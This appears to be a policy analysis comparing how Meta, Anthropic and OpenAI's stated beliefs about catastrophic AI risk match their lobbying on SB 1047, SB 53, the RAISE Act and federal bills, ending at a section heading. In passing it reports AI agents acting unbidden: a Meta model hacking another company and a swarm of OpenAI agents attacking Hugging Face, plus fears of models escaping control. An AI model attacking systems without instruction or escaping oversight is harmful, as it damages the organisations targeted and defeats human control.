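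In September, Zuckerberg replied on X to a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down together. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he argued that each laboratory already has reason to move at a safe pace, because users will avoid AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems cause. He also endorsed outside evaluators as good practice. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had called safety an engineering problem that gives little reason for new regulation.

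Liability gives companies less incentive to prevent catastrophes than to prevent ordinary accidents. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and victims may struggle to trace an attack to a model that strangers downloaded and altered. The penalties in SB 1047 would have strengthened the incentive, but Meta opposed the bill.

### Meta's record on specific laws

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta pressed EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 to spare general-purpose models from strict obligations and to exempt open-source systems. In 2024 it lobbied against SB 1047, arguing that the requirements, including risk assessments before release and licensing, were too broad, though the bill did not require a license. In 2025 it called for federal preemption of state AI laws.

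Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act that year through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. This is indirect evidence of Meta's own position, but the AI Alliance's opposition is stronger evidence than a letter from a group Meta had only joined, because Meta co-founded the alliance with IBM.

Meta took no public position on SB 53 while California's legislature debated it. After the governor signed it, a Meta spokesman called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation. Approval at that point required no sacrifice from the company and could no longer help the bill pass, so the policy score for it is 0 at most.

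Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. According to PPC Land, Meta cited legal uncertainty, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, added that the code went well beyond the AI Act. Either complaint could be sincere, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, so an objection to, say, the copyright rules does not explain why it rejected the whole code. A year later it signed a different EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

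Meta has also spent heavily on state elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reported that in 2025 Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can operate in several states, and $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* named two newer super PACs, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The reported total was still $65 million, so the new groups apparently draw on the same money.

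By October 2026 the two older committees had refunded $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" without explaining them. The remaining $40 million shows that Meta wants friendlier state governments, but it is weak evidence of Meta's views on safety laws in particular, because the same politicians decide whether Meta can build its data centers.

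In 2026 the debate turned to whether the government should examine models before release. The Trump administration was setting up a voluntary 30-day review, and Quartz (2026) quoted Zuckerberg's objection that 30 or 60 days is "quite a meaningful amount of time" in such a fast-moving field. His August essay proposed that developers instead give the government copies of a model during training, so that the review could start earlier without delaying the release. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that the finished one has, so officials could clear a copy that is safer than the released model.

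*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large developers and found that Meta rejects the premise of pre-release review in its essay and does not mention external audits. The checkpoint offer has no penalties and gives the government no power to act on what it finds. Under the scoring rule, the offer does not count as a substitute for a binding law.

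Zuckerberg seems to object even to a regulator run by the industry. *Mark Zuckerberg Told Trump How He Felt About Possible AI Regulatory Agency* (Charles, 2026) reported that he called the president to oppose a White House plan modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerages police themselves under federal supervision. Industry would have run either option under consideration, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Zuckerberg did sign the voluntary White House accord later that month.

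Based on this record, Meta's policy score is −1 in each year from 2024 to 2026. The evidence is strongest for 2024, when the company itself lobbied against a specific bill, and weaker for 2026, when part of the evidence is a reported phone call.

### Who controls Meta and who pays for its AI

Zuckerberg can keep these positions even if other shareholders disagree. He owns most of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes. In the August essay he promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This would be a real check on his managers but a weaker one on Zuckerberg, because his votes decide who sits on the board.

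For years Meta paid for its AI with advertising revenue, which PPC Land reports was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But spending on data centers and equipment reached $31.08 billion that quarter, and free cash flow (what remains after such investment) fell to $784 million from $8.55 billion a year earlier. Mint's *Meta eyes global expansion for its $145 billion AI push* reports that free cash flow fell to −$2.12 billion in the third quarter, the first time it had been negative since Meta went public in 2012. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that in October the company announced a plan to raise nearly $100 billion, its first sale of new shares since the listing.

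Meta fought SB 1047 two years before it needed that money, so a company can oppose safety laws without having new investors to please. Because the new shares will carry no votes, their buyers will not be able to overrule Zuckerberg.

### Whether Meta's gap is really zero

In 2024 Meta saw little danger from AI and opposed rules to address it, so its policy positions matched its beliefs. Its safety framework makes a belief score of 0 hard to defend after early 2025. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* reported that the first version, which Meta published before California required such documents, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. Meta lists an outcome only if it would be devastating, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable,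 and if Meta can trace a plausible path to it.

The framework and the August essay differ in tone and sometimes in substance:

| Danger | What Meta lists or assumes in its framework | What Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attacks that cause mass casualties or large losses, automated discovery of serious software flaws, fraud on a vast scale | Widely used open-source systems have proved more secure |
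| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons within reach of low-skilled groups; new biological weapons from expert ones | The risk calls for humility; adjust if harmful examples emerge |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic harm would eventually follow | AI that sets its own goals is not inherently harmful if power stays balanced |

The last row is close to a contradiction. In the framework, Meta defines loss of control as humans permanently losing the ability to direct, contain or shut down a powerful system, and it assumes that such a system would eventually do catastrophic harm. Zuckerberg might answer that an AI with its own goals is still under control if other systems can check it, but a balance among systems would not help much if those other systems were also beyond anyone's control.

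On paper, the framework restricts the release and development of dangerous models. Meta rates a model "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the listed catastrophes, and may then release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk. It rates a model "critical" if continued development could contribute to one of them, or if release would make a catastrophe possible in a way that Meta can't mitigate. It may then continue development only if the risks are "within acceptable levels". The chief AI officer or a director who reports to that officer makes the decision, so the executive in charge of building the models can also approve them.

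Some of the second version seems written to comply with the law, so it may not reflect what Meta's executives believe. For example, Meta promises to assess the risks of models it uses internally and to send authorities a summary, which is close to what SB 53 requires. Legal requirements explain less of the first version, so it is better evidence of the executives' beliefs, even though it covered fewer dangers.

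A belief score of 1 has described Meta better than 0 since the first framework, though 0 is still the more natural score for 2024. A score of 1 gives Meta a gap of 1, half that of a company with the same policies and a belief score of 2.

The Muse delay adds little to this. In a post quoted by The Business Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg weighs in on AI safety; favours evaluators over slowdown*, Zuckerberg said Meta held back its Muse model for "several months to focus on safety and security". He did not say what the safety work found, and "security" may mean problems well short of catastrophe. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was because the model wasn't ready. Even if the delay was for the reasons he gave, it supports his claim that companies will slow down without a law, so it fits his policy position.

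It fits his other arguments less well. In August he wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead, yet by his own account Meta had slowed one of its releases by several months. He could say that a voluntary pause at one company is different from a mandatory pause at all of them, particularly if that company was behind at the time. But then his objection would be to who decides on the delay, and would depend less on the danger from China.

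So Meta has a small gap from 2025 onward. Zuckerberg's explanation is that the dangers exist, but companies have enough reason to manage them, and rules that slow releases create a worse danger. This explanation depends on doubtful claims about liability and competition, but if he believes them, his opposition to binding rules is consistent with his beliefs.

### Whether the belief follows from the interest

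A harder objection is that Meta's beliefs may be a product of its interests. Until recently Meta gave its best models away, so a law making developers liable for what others do with a model would have affected it more than companies that keep their models on their own servers. It also gains from releasing products quickly. If those interests led its executives to conclude that AI is not very dangerous, Meta's policy positions may be self-interested even though they match its beliefs.

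Several critics suspected as much. The Week's *Meta* quoted Will Oremus of The Atlantic, who mocked the essay for presenting the sole commander of a $1.5 trillion company as a critic of corporate power. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. PPC Land found that the essay never mentions advertising, the business that pays for everything the essay describes. These observations show that the belief is convenient, but it could still be sincere, true, or both.

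Zuckerberg's 2017 remark and LeCun's 2019 essay came years before Meta released its first Llama model in 2023 and before any legislature had drafted a law on frontier AI. The wish to protect open models from safety laws therefore can't have produced their views. But both men already worked for a company that used AI throughout its products and had reason to dislike public fear of it, so their views may still have grown out of a more general commercial interest.

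LeCun has left Meta, so if he keeps dismissing extinction risk, loyalty to the company is not the reason. That would be modest evidence that his view is sincere, because he left to start his own AI company, which also benefits from light regulation, and because scientists seldom abandon positions they have defended in public for years. It would also be little evidence of what Zuckerberg, who decides Meta's policy, believes.

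A change in Meta's interests is more informative. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, describe how the company had turned over the previous year or so to proprietary models it could charge for. A company selling closed models can profit from saying that powerful AI is too dangerous to give away. Zuckerberg instead kept playing down the danger and promised to resume open releases. This is evidence against the idea that his beliefs simply follow whatever business model Meta has at the time. They could still reflect a longer-lasting interest in fast releases and few rules, which grew as Meta's spending rose.

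Chan and Ortutay reported that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face, which used open models to patch its systems after an attack, as evidence for openness, and did not treat the recent hacking incidents as a reason for tighter control. His reading of the Hugging Face case is defensible, but he counted an AI attack in favor of the policy he already preferred. He had not said in advance what kind of incident would change his mind. The closest he has come is a 2024 podcast remark about a significant change in capabilities, which is too vague to test.

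The small gap between Meta's risk beliefs and its policy positions can't count against motivated reasoning as an explanation, because people whose stake shapes their beliefs strongly enough will stop seeing the danger, and the gap will disappear. Meta is still a useful baseline because it shows which arguments a company makes when it isn't especially worried about catastrophe: that rules slow innovation, that state laws conflict, and that China will catch up. If a company that says it is worried makes the same arguments, its stated fears have not visibly changed its position.

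If concentrated power is the main danger, as Zuckerberg says, Meta should be willing to publish the weights of its strongest models even when it could earn more by selling access to them. Giving up that income would be the best evidence that he means what he says. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and promised the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company had caught up with the leaders, so keeping to an open policy would now cost it more than when its models were behind.

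## Anthropic: strong warnings and growing support for binding rules

Anthropic's leaders have warned of catastrophe since 2023, and the company repeats the warnings in its letters and reports, so its belief score is 2 throughout. Its policy record has changed much more. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove most of the enforcement powers in SB 1047. By November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted officials to be able to stop companies from training dangerous models.

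The warnings have also grown more urgent. In 2024 the company wrote that most current systems could not cause a catastrophe but that near-future ones probably could. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei was warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage. Some of his staff agree. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to a later column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series, Anthropic's alignment-science lead, who still works there, responded that AI could indeed kill humanity and put the odds of that in the next decade at over 10%. Such statements from staff make it harder to dismiss the company's warnings as marketing, though a company can profit from a fear that its employees sincerely hold.

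### The two letters on SB 1047

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a "Support If Amended" letter to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee. It declined to support SB 1047 as written and promised support only if legislators made all of its changes. At that stage the bill let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan, even if nobody had come to harm. Anthropic wanted to limit this "pre-harm enforcement" to three situations: a company fails to write, publish or carry out a plan, it makes false statements about the plan, or a catastrophe is imminent. It also asked legislators to:

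- abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state agency that would have helped define the standards for safety plans;
- stop courts from ordering a company to delete a model, and let them order it to lock the model away instead;
- remove the references to criminal penalties and perjury;
- protect whistleblowers only if they were direct employees reporting false statements or breaches of the safety plan;
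- give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, the period that SB 53 later adopted.

In return, Anthropic proposed that an AI company share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its safety plan contributed to it, even if a terrorist carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that although courts don't hold laptop makers responsible for what terrorists do with laptops, an AI developer can train its system to refuse to help.

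Anthropic wanted less enforcement mainly because it thought nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. It had spent months writing its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building AI models might well require the wrong things.

Legislators then made many of the changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On August 21, in a letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei, who signed the letter, added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He still worried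 that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

ControlAI presents this episode as hypocrisy because Amodei had said AI might cause large-scale destruction within one to three years, yet his company lobbied to allow fines only after a catastrophe. The charge is a mostly fair description of the July proposal, but it omits the three exceptions. ControlAI also accuses Anthropic of lobbying against audits. The July letter doesn't mention the bill's audits, but its proposed limits on enforcement apparently would have kept the state from punishing a company for skipping one.

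This was a gap if liability after a disaster is weaker than enforcement before one. For catastrophes it is weaker, since a bankrupt company can't compensate thousands of victims. A strict coder would therefore score Anthropic's policy as −1 in July 2024, giving it the maximum gap of 2 for about four weeks. A score of 0 seems fairer because Anthropic proposed specific amendments that kept a binding duty to have a safety plan, and it gave proportionate support when it got roughly half of them. A company using the amendments as a pretext would more likely have raised new objections.

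### Disclosure laws, but little more, in 2025

Anthropic lobbied against an attempt by Republicans in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that this angered White House staff, who complained at a meeting and pointed to the former Biden officials Anthropic employed. Most technology executives were then trying to win the administration's favor.

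Amodei made the case in a New York Times opinion piece that June. He called the moratorium too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The standard would require developers to publish how they test for dangers and what they do about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did so voluntarily, but Amodei thought companies might lose the incentive to disclose as their models became more powerful.

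Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Complying would require little change from Anthropic, because it already published most of what SB 53 requires. The endorsement was riskier politically, because the White House opposed state AI laws.

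Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act is harder to fit into this record. In 2025 Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticized the bill, which at that point would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. After the governor cut it down to something close to SB 53, Anthropic supported it, and Amodei now lists it among the laws the company helped to pass. Anthropic was thus fairly consistent from 2024 to early 2026 in accepting duties to disclose and resisting letting the state decide how safe a model must be. But SB 53 was much weaker than the version of the RAISE Act that Clark criticized, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't fully offset his criticism. As late as January 2026, Amodei was still describing transparency laws as "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

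### A request for the power to block releases

In June 2026 Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. He explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 he could foresee the risks but not their exact form, so a detailed law would probably have missed them. He wrote that he changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that the danger had arrived.

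He now wanted the government to treat advanced AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if it found the risks unacceptable. Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. Pielemeier and colleagues found that among the five developers they compared, Anthropic gave the most detail on how to keep assessors independent, including the idea of assigning them to companies at random.

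In the framework, Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures the company was proposing. In Illinois, Anthropic backed SB 315, which included mandatory audits, and opposed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability.

This change is a fair test of the argument that regulation is premature, because Anthropic had said in advance when it might accept stricter rules. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei wrote that detailed rules could make sense in perhaps two to three years, once the industry had settled on good practices. About 22 months later, he asked for mandatory testing, citing evidence of danger rather than settled practices. He therefore changed his position roughly on schedule, but for a different reason. Even so, if Anthropic had only been stalling, it could easily have justified waiting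 longer.

### The draft bill of October

Anthropic's private lobbying was more cautious than its public proposal. On October 16 Politico reported that the company had been showing congressional offices a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, which left out automated research, the fourth danger on the June list. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the suspension, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

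That trigger is close to the exception for imminent catastrophes in the July 2024 letter. In June 2026 Amodei had asked for more than that, because a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent.

The draft would also have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported.

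Critics argued that Anthropic had broken its own condition for preemption. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their reactions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, said the draft was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than existing state law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, thought the country would be less protected with the bill than without it. He objected that courts would have to weigh the harm a suspension did to the developer, and that states would apparently lose the power to suspend dangerous models themselves.

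Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said its provisions on auditors' access to information were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But the draft gave officials less power than the act did to write rules and shut models down, and it didn't require auditors to have a license. Bullock also suggested that a company that takes safety seriously might want weak emergency powers because a president who disliked the company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

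Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces. He said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. The draft's damage thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the bar for halting a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised to revise the preemption clause. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, which even Mowshowitz considered a big improvement.

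Bargainers usually open by asking for more than they would accept, but Anthropic opened by asking for less than its own published position, though that may be sensible with a divided Congress. Its fear of political abuse may explain the court order, but not why companies could choose and pay their own evaluators, when in June Anthropic had suggested assigning them at random.

On November 30 Amodei went further than he had in June, setting out five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would let authorities stop training and internal use, as well as releases, if a model posed an unacceptable risk or lacked the safeguards its abilities required. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". He also opposed giving companies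 immunity from lawsuits in exchange for compliance. The principles are public and strict, but they are an outline, and the October draft is the only legislative text Anthropic is known to have shown to Congress.

| Period | Main evidence | Policy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Would not support SB 1047 unless amended | 0 (a strict coder: −1) | 0 (or 2) |
| August 2024 | Benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh" costs | 0 | 0 |
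| 2025 | Endorsed SB 53, fought the moratorium, criticized the first RAISE Act | +1 | 0 |
| January to September 2026 | Backed audits in Illinois and federal power to block releases | +1 | 0 |
| October 2026 | Draft bill with a high bar and broad preemption | +1, disputed | 0 |
| November 2026 | Five principles; federal law as a floor | +1 | 0 |

The October score is disputed because the draft would bind developers but remove stronger rules in some states. If Calvin is right that the draft would leave people less protected overall, promoting it counts as opposition, and the October gap is 2.

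### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the scaling policy

The term "pacing" comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on September 12. Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He thought this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face in July without instructions to do so. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior.

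He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

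Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which lets outsiders look at what a company does. Amodei made the second step, which slows the company down, depend on what rivals do.

The same condition had appeared in Anthropic's own rules seven months earlier. The original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if the company could not make its models safe enough. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Withdrawing the promise to stop alone and later asking for an arrangement under which everyone would slow together both fit the collective-action explanation.

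Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists nine examples Calvin gives of Anthropic acting against its stated fears, including the rewrite. Others are deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Calvin says has no binding provisions on internal use of models. In a long reply, Amodei called the spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the new policy documents as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the October draft better. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, while selected partners used them to fix security flaws. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to drive away legitimate biologists, and it refuses to sell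 to companies under Chinese control.

Anthropic's scaling policy is relevant to what laws should require, though it doesn't create a belief-policy gap, which concerns only positions on laws. In 2024 Anthropic told California to leave the content of safety plans to the companies, arguing that they would improve the plans through experience. Two years of experience led Anthropic to weaken the most important promise in its own plan. A law that makes companies follow whatever plan they write, as SB 53 does, would not have prevented that. This strengthens the case for the outside standards that Anthropic resisted in 2024 and now supports.

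Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced voluntary measures along with his five principles. According to Mynavi News, the company moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continue. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

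The outside evaluators have started work, but Mowshowitz reports that they don't have full employee-like access, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders can't easily tell a delay for safety from a project that was running late.

### Who owns and governs Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and were meant to choose a majority over time. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't profit from fast releases. But Anthropic doesn't need their approval to send lobbying letters, and under the trust's original design a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees'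 consent.

Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest investors, and lobbyists for both supported federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025 while Anthropic fought it. If investor pressure determined Anthropic's positions, one would expect the company to have stayed quiet that year.

Anthropic may now face pressure from the public market. The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed a draft for a share offering in early June 2026, and the company listed on Nasdaq in November. Before the listing, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek financial paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, so investors evidently didn't punish the company for it, though one day's trading proves little.

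Anthropic's warnings became more urgent and its proposals stricter as its reported valuation rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $60 billion in mid-2025 and nearly $1 trillion by June 2026. Motivated reasoning would lead us to expect the opposite, with a company talking less about danger as it has more to lose. The one exception to this trend is the October draft, which came weeks before the listing.

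In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation matches the company's stated views, and is less than a third of what Meta put into its own super PACs. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 over a year in California on policies that favor data centers. The lobbying totals don't show what Anthropic asked for, and they cover both the October draft and the campaign for stricter rules.

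### Regulatory capture or conviction

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. On this view, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies, and that startups are among its most important customers. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare them the burden. The exemptions still count against Sacks's version of the charge, since a company that wanted to keep newcomers out would ask for a low threshold. In 2024 Anthropic instead proposed letting a California agency raise SB 1047's threshold, so that the law would cover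 fewer models.

The exemptions don't rule out a subtler kind of regulatory capture. Disclosure laws place almost no burden on Anthropic and a heavier one on large rivals that publish less. Pacing AI development could also preserve the current ranking of companies while Anthropic is near the top, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar accusation on behalf of Chinese developers, describing the September essay as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

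Other critics suspect the warnings are a sales pitch. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for the world's laboratories to slow or pause only days after filing for its share offering. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found that the call lacked specifics. The timing is suspicious, and the offering may have influenced when Anthropic spoke. But it can't have produced the beliefs, because Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years, and he asked for the strictest rules after the shares were already trading.

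A sincere company and a calculating one would both have backed SB 53, so Anthropic's past endorsements don't show which it is. The two should differ over rules that expose Anthropic to more risk than its rivals. Emergency powers held by an unfriendly administration are the clearest example, and Anthropic tried to narrow them in October. Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place, as Amodei says he wants. If the rewrite also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without first asking a judge, as the original bill did, an endorsement from Anthropic would be strong evidence of conviction. If Anthropic objects to the emergency power again, outsiders will have to judge whether it fears political retaliation or effective regulation.

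## OpenAI: a position that changed several times

Between May 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI asked for federal licensing of AI, then for protection from state safety laws, then for mandatory national rules. Its stated beliefs about the risks of AI changed much less.

Altman signed the statement on extinction two weeks after he testified to the Senate in May 2023, and in July OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. OpenAI's belief score is therefore 2.

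OpenAI was less keen on strict rules in Europe, where legislators were drafting a law. That June, Time reported, based on documents from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. The lobbying came before Altman's testimony, and the category mostly concerned uses such as hiring and policing, so he did not break his word. Still, his company had sought lighter rules in Europe before he asked for strict ones in the United States, which had no bill. The testimony supports a policy score of +1 for 2023, or 0 if a coder counts the European lobbying, and the gap is zero with either score.

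### The letter against SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated August 21, 2024, the same day Anthropic gave the bill qualified support. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. His main argument was that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear dangers because they are matters of national security and it has the expertise. He argued that if states set up their own offices, they would compete with the federal government for the same few specialists. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the country against China, and that engineers and companies might leave California.

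Leaving California would not have helped a company much, because the bill covered developers that did business there wherever they were based. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, although Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols, but not to the protocols themselves.

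That objection is less convincing because OpenAI did not back the same duties in federal law. Kwon listed three federal bills that the company supported: one to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, one to widen access to research computing, and one to fund AI education. None would have required anything of OpenAI. He also cited the company's voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI therefore scores −1 on policy for 2024, which, with its belief score of 2, gives it the maximum gap.

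### Relief from state laws in 2025

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the Trump White House a set of proposals on March 13. He proposed that AI companies let the federal government evaluate their models, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", in return for protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had vetoed it months earlier. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted him saying part of the incentive ought to be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

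Kwon had said he wanted federal regulation, but Lehane asked for preemption without any binding federal duties to replace the state ones. He cited 781 AI bills in state legislatures, most of which did not concern catastrophic risk. He also argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, but the same is true of federal laws, so this argument would count against regulating AI at all.

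In August, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom with a more modest request, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately on both grounds, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models.

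The European half of this request was reasonable, because the code's safety chapter covers most of what SB 53 requires and the AI Act backs that chapter with large fines. The federal half was unreasonable, because a company can satisfy a voluntary testing agreement without publishing a safety plan or protecting whistleblowers. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". But SB 53 was hardly slowing anybody, and OpenAI proposed no comparable rule to replace it.

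Lehane now counts SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That was true by June 2026, but in August 2025 the company was asking for a way around the bill. Its policy score for 2025 is −1. Its belief score is less certain. Altman sounded more optimistic by then, and the March proposals focus on prosperity and China, but OpenAI's safety framework still described severe harms. A belief score of 1 or 2 is therefore defensible, and the gap equals that score.

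### Two Illinois bills and "reverse federalism"

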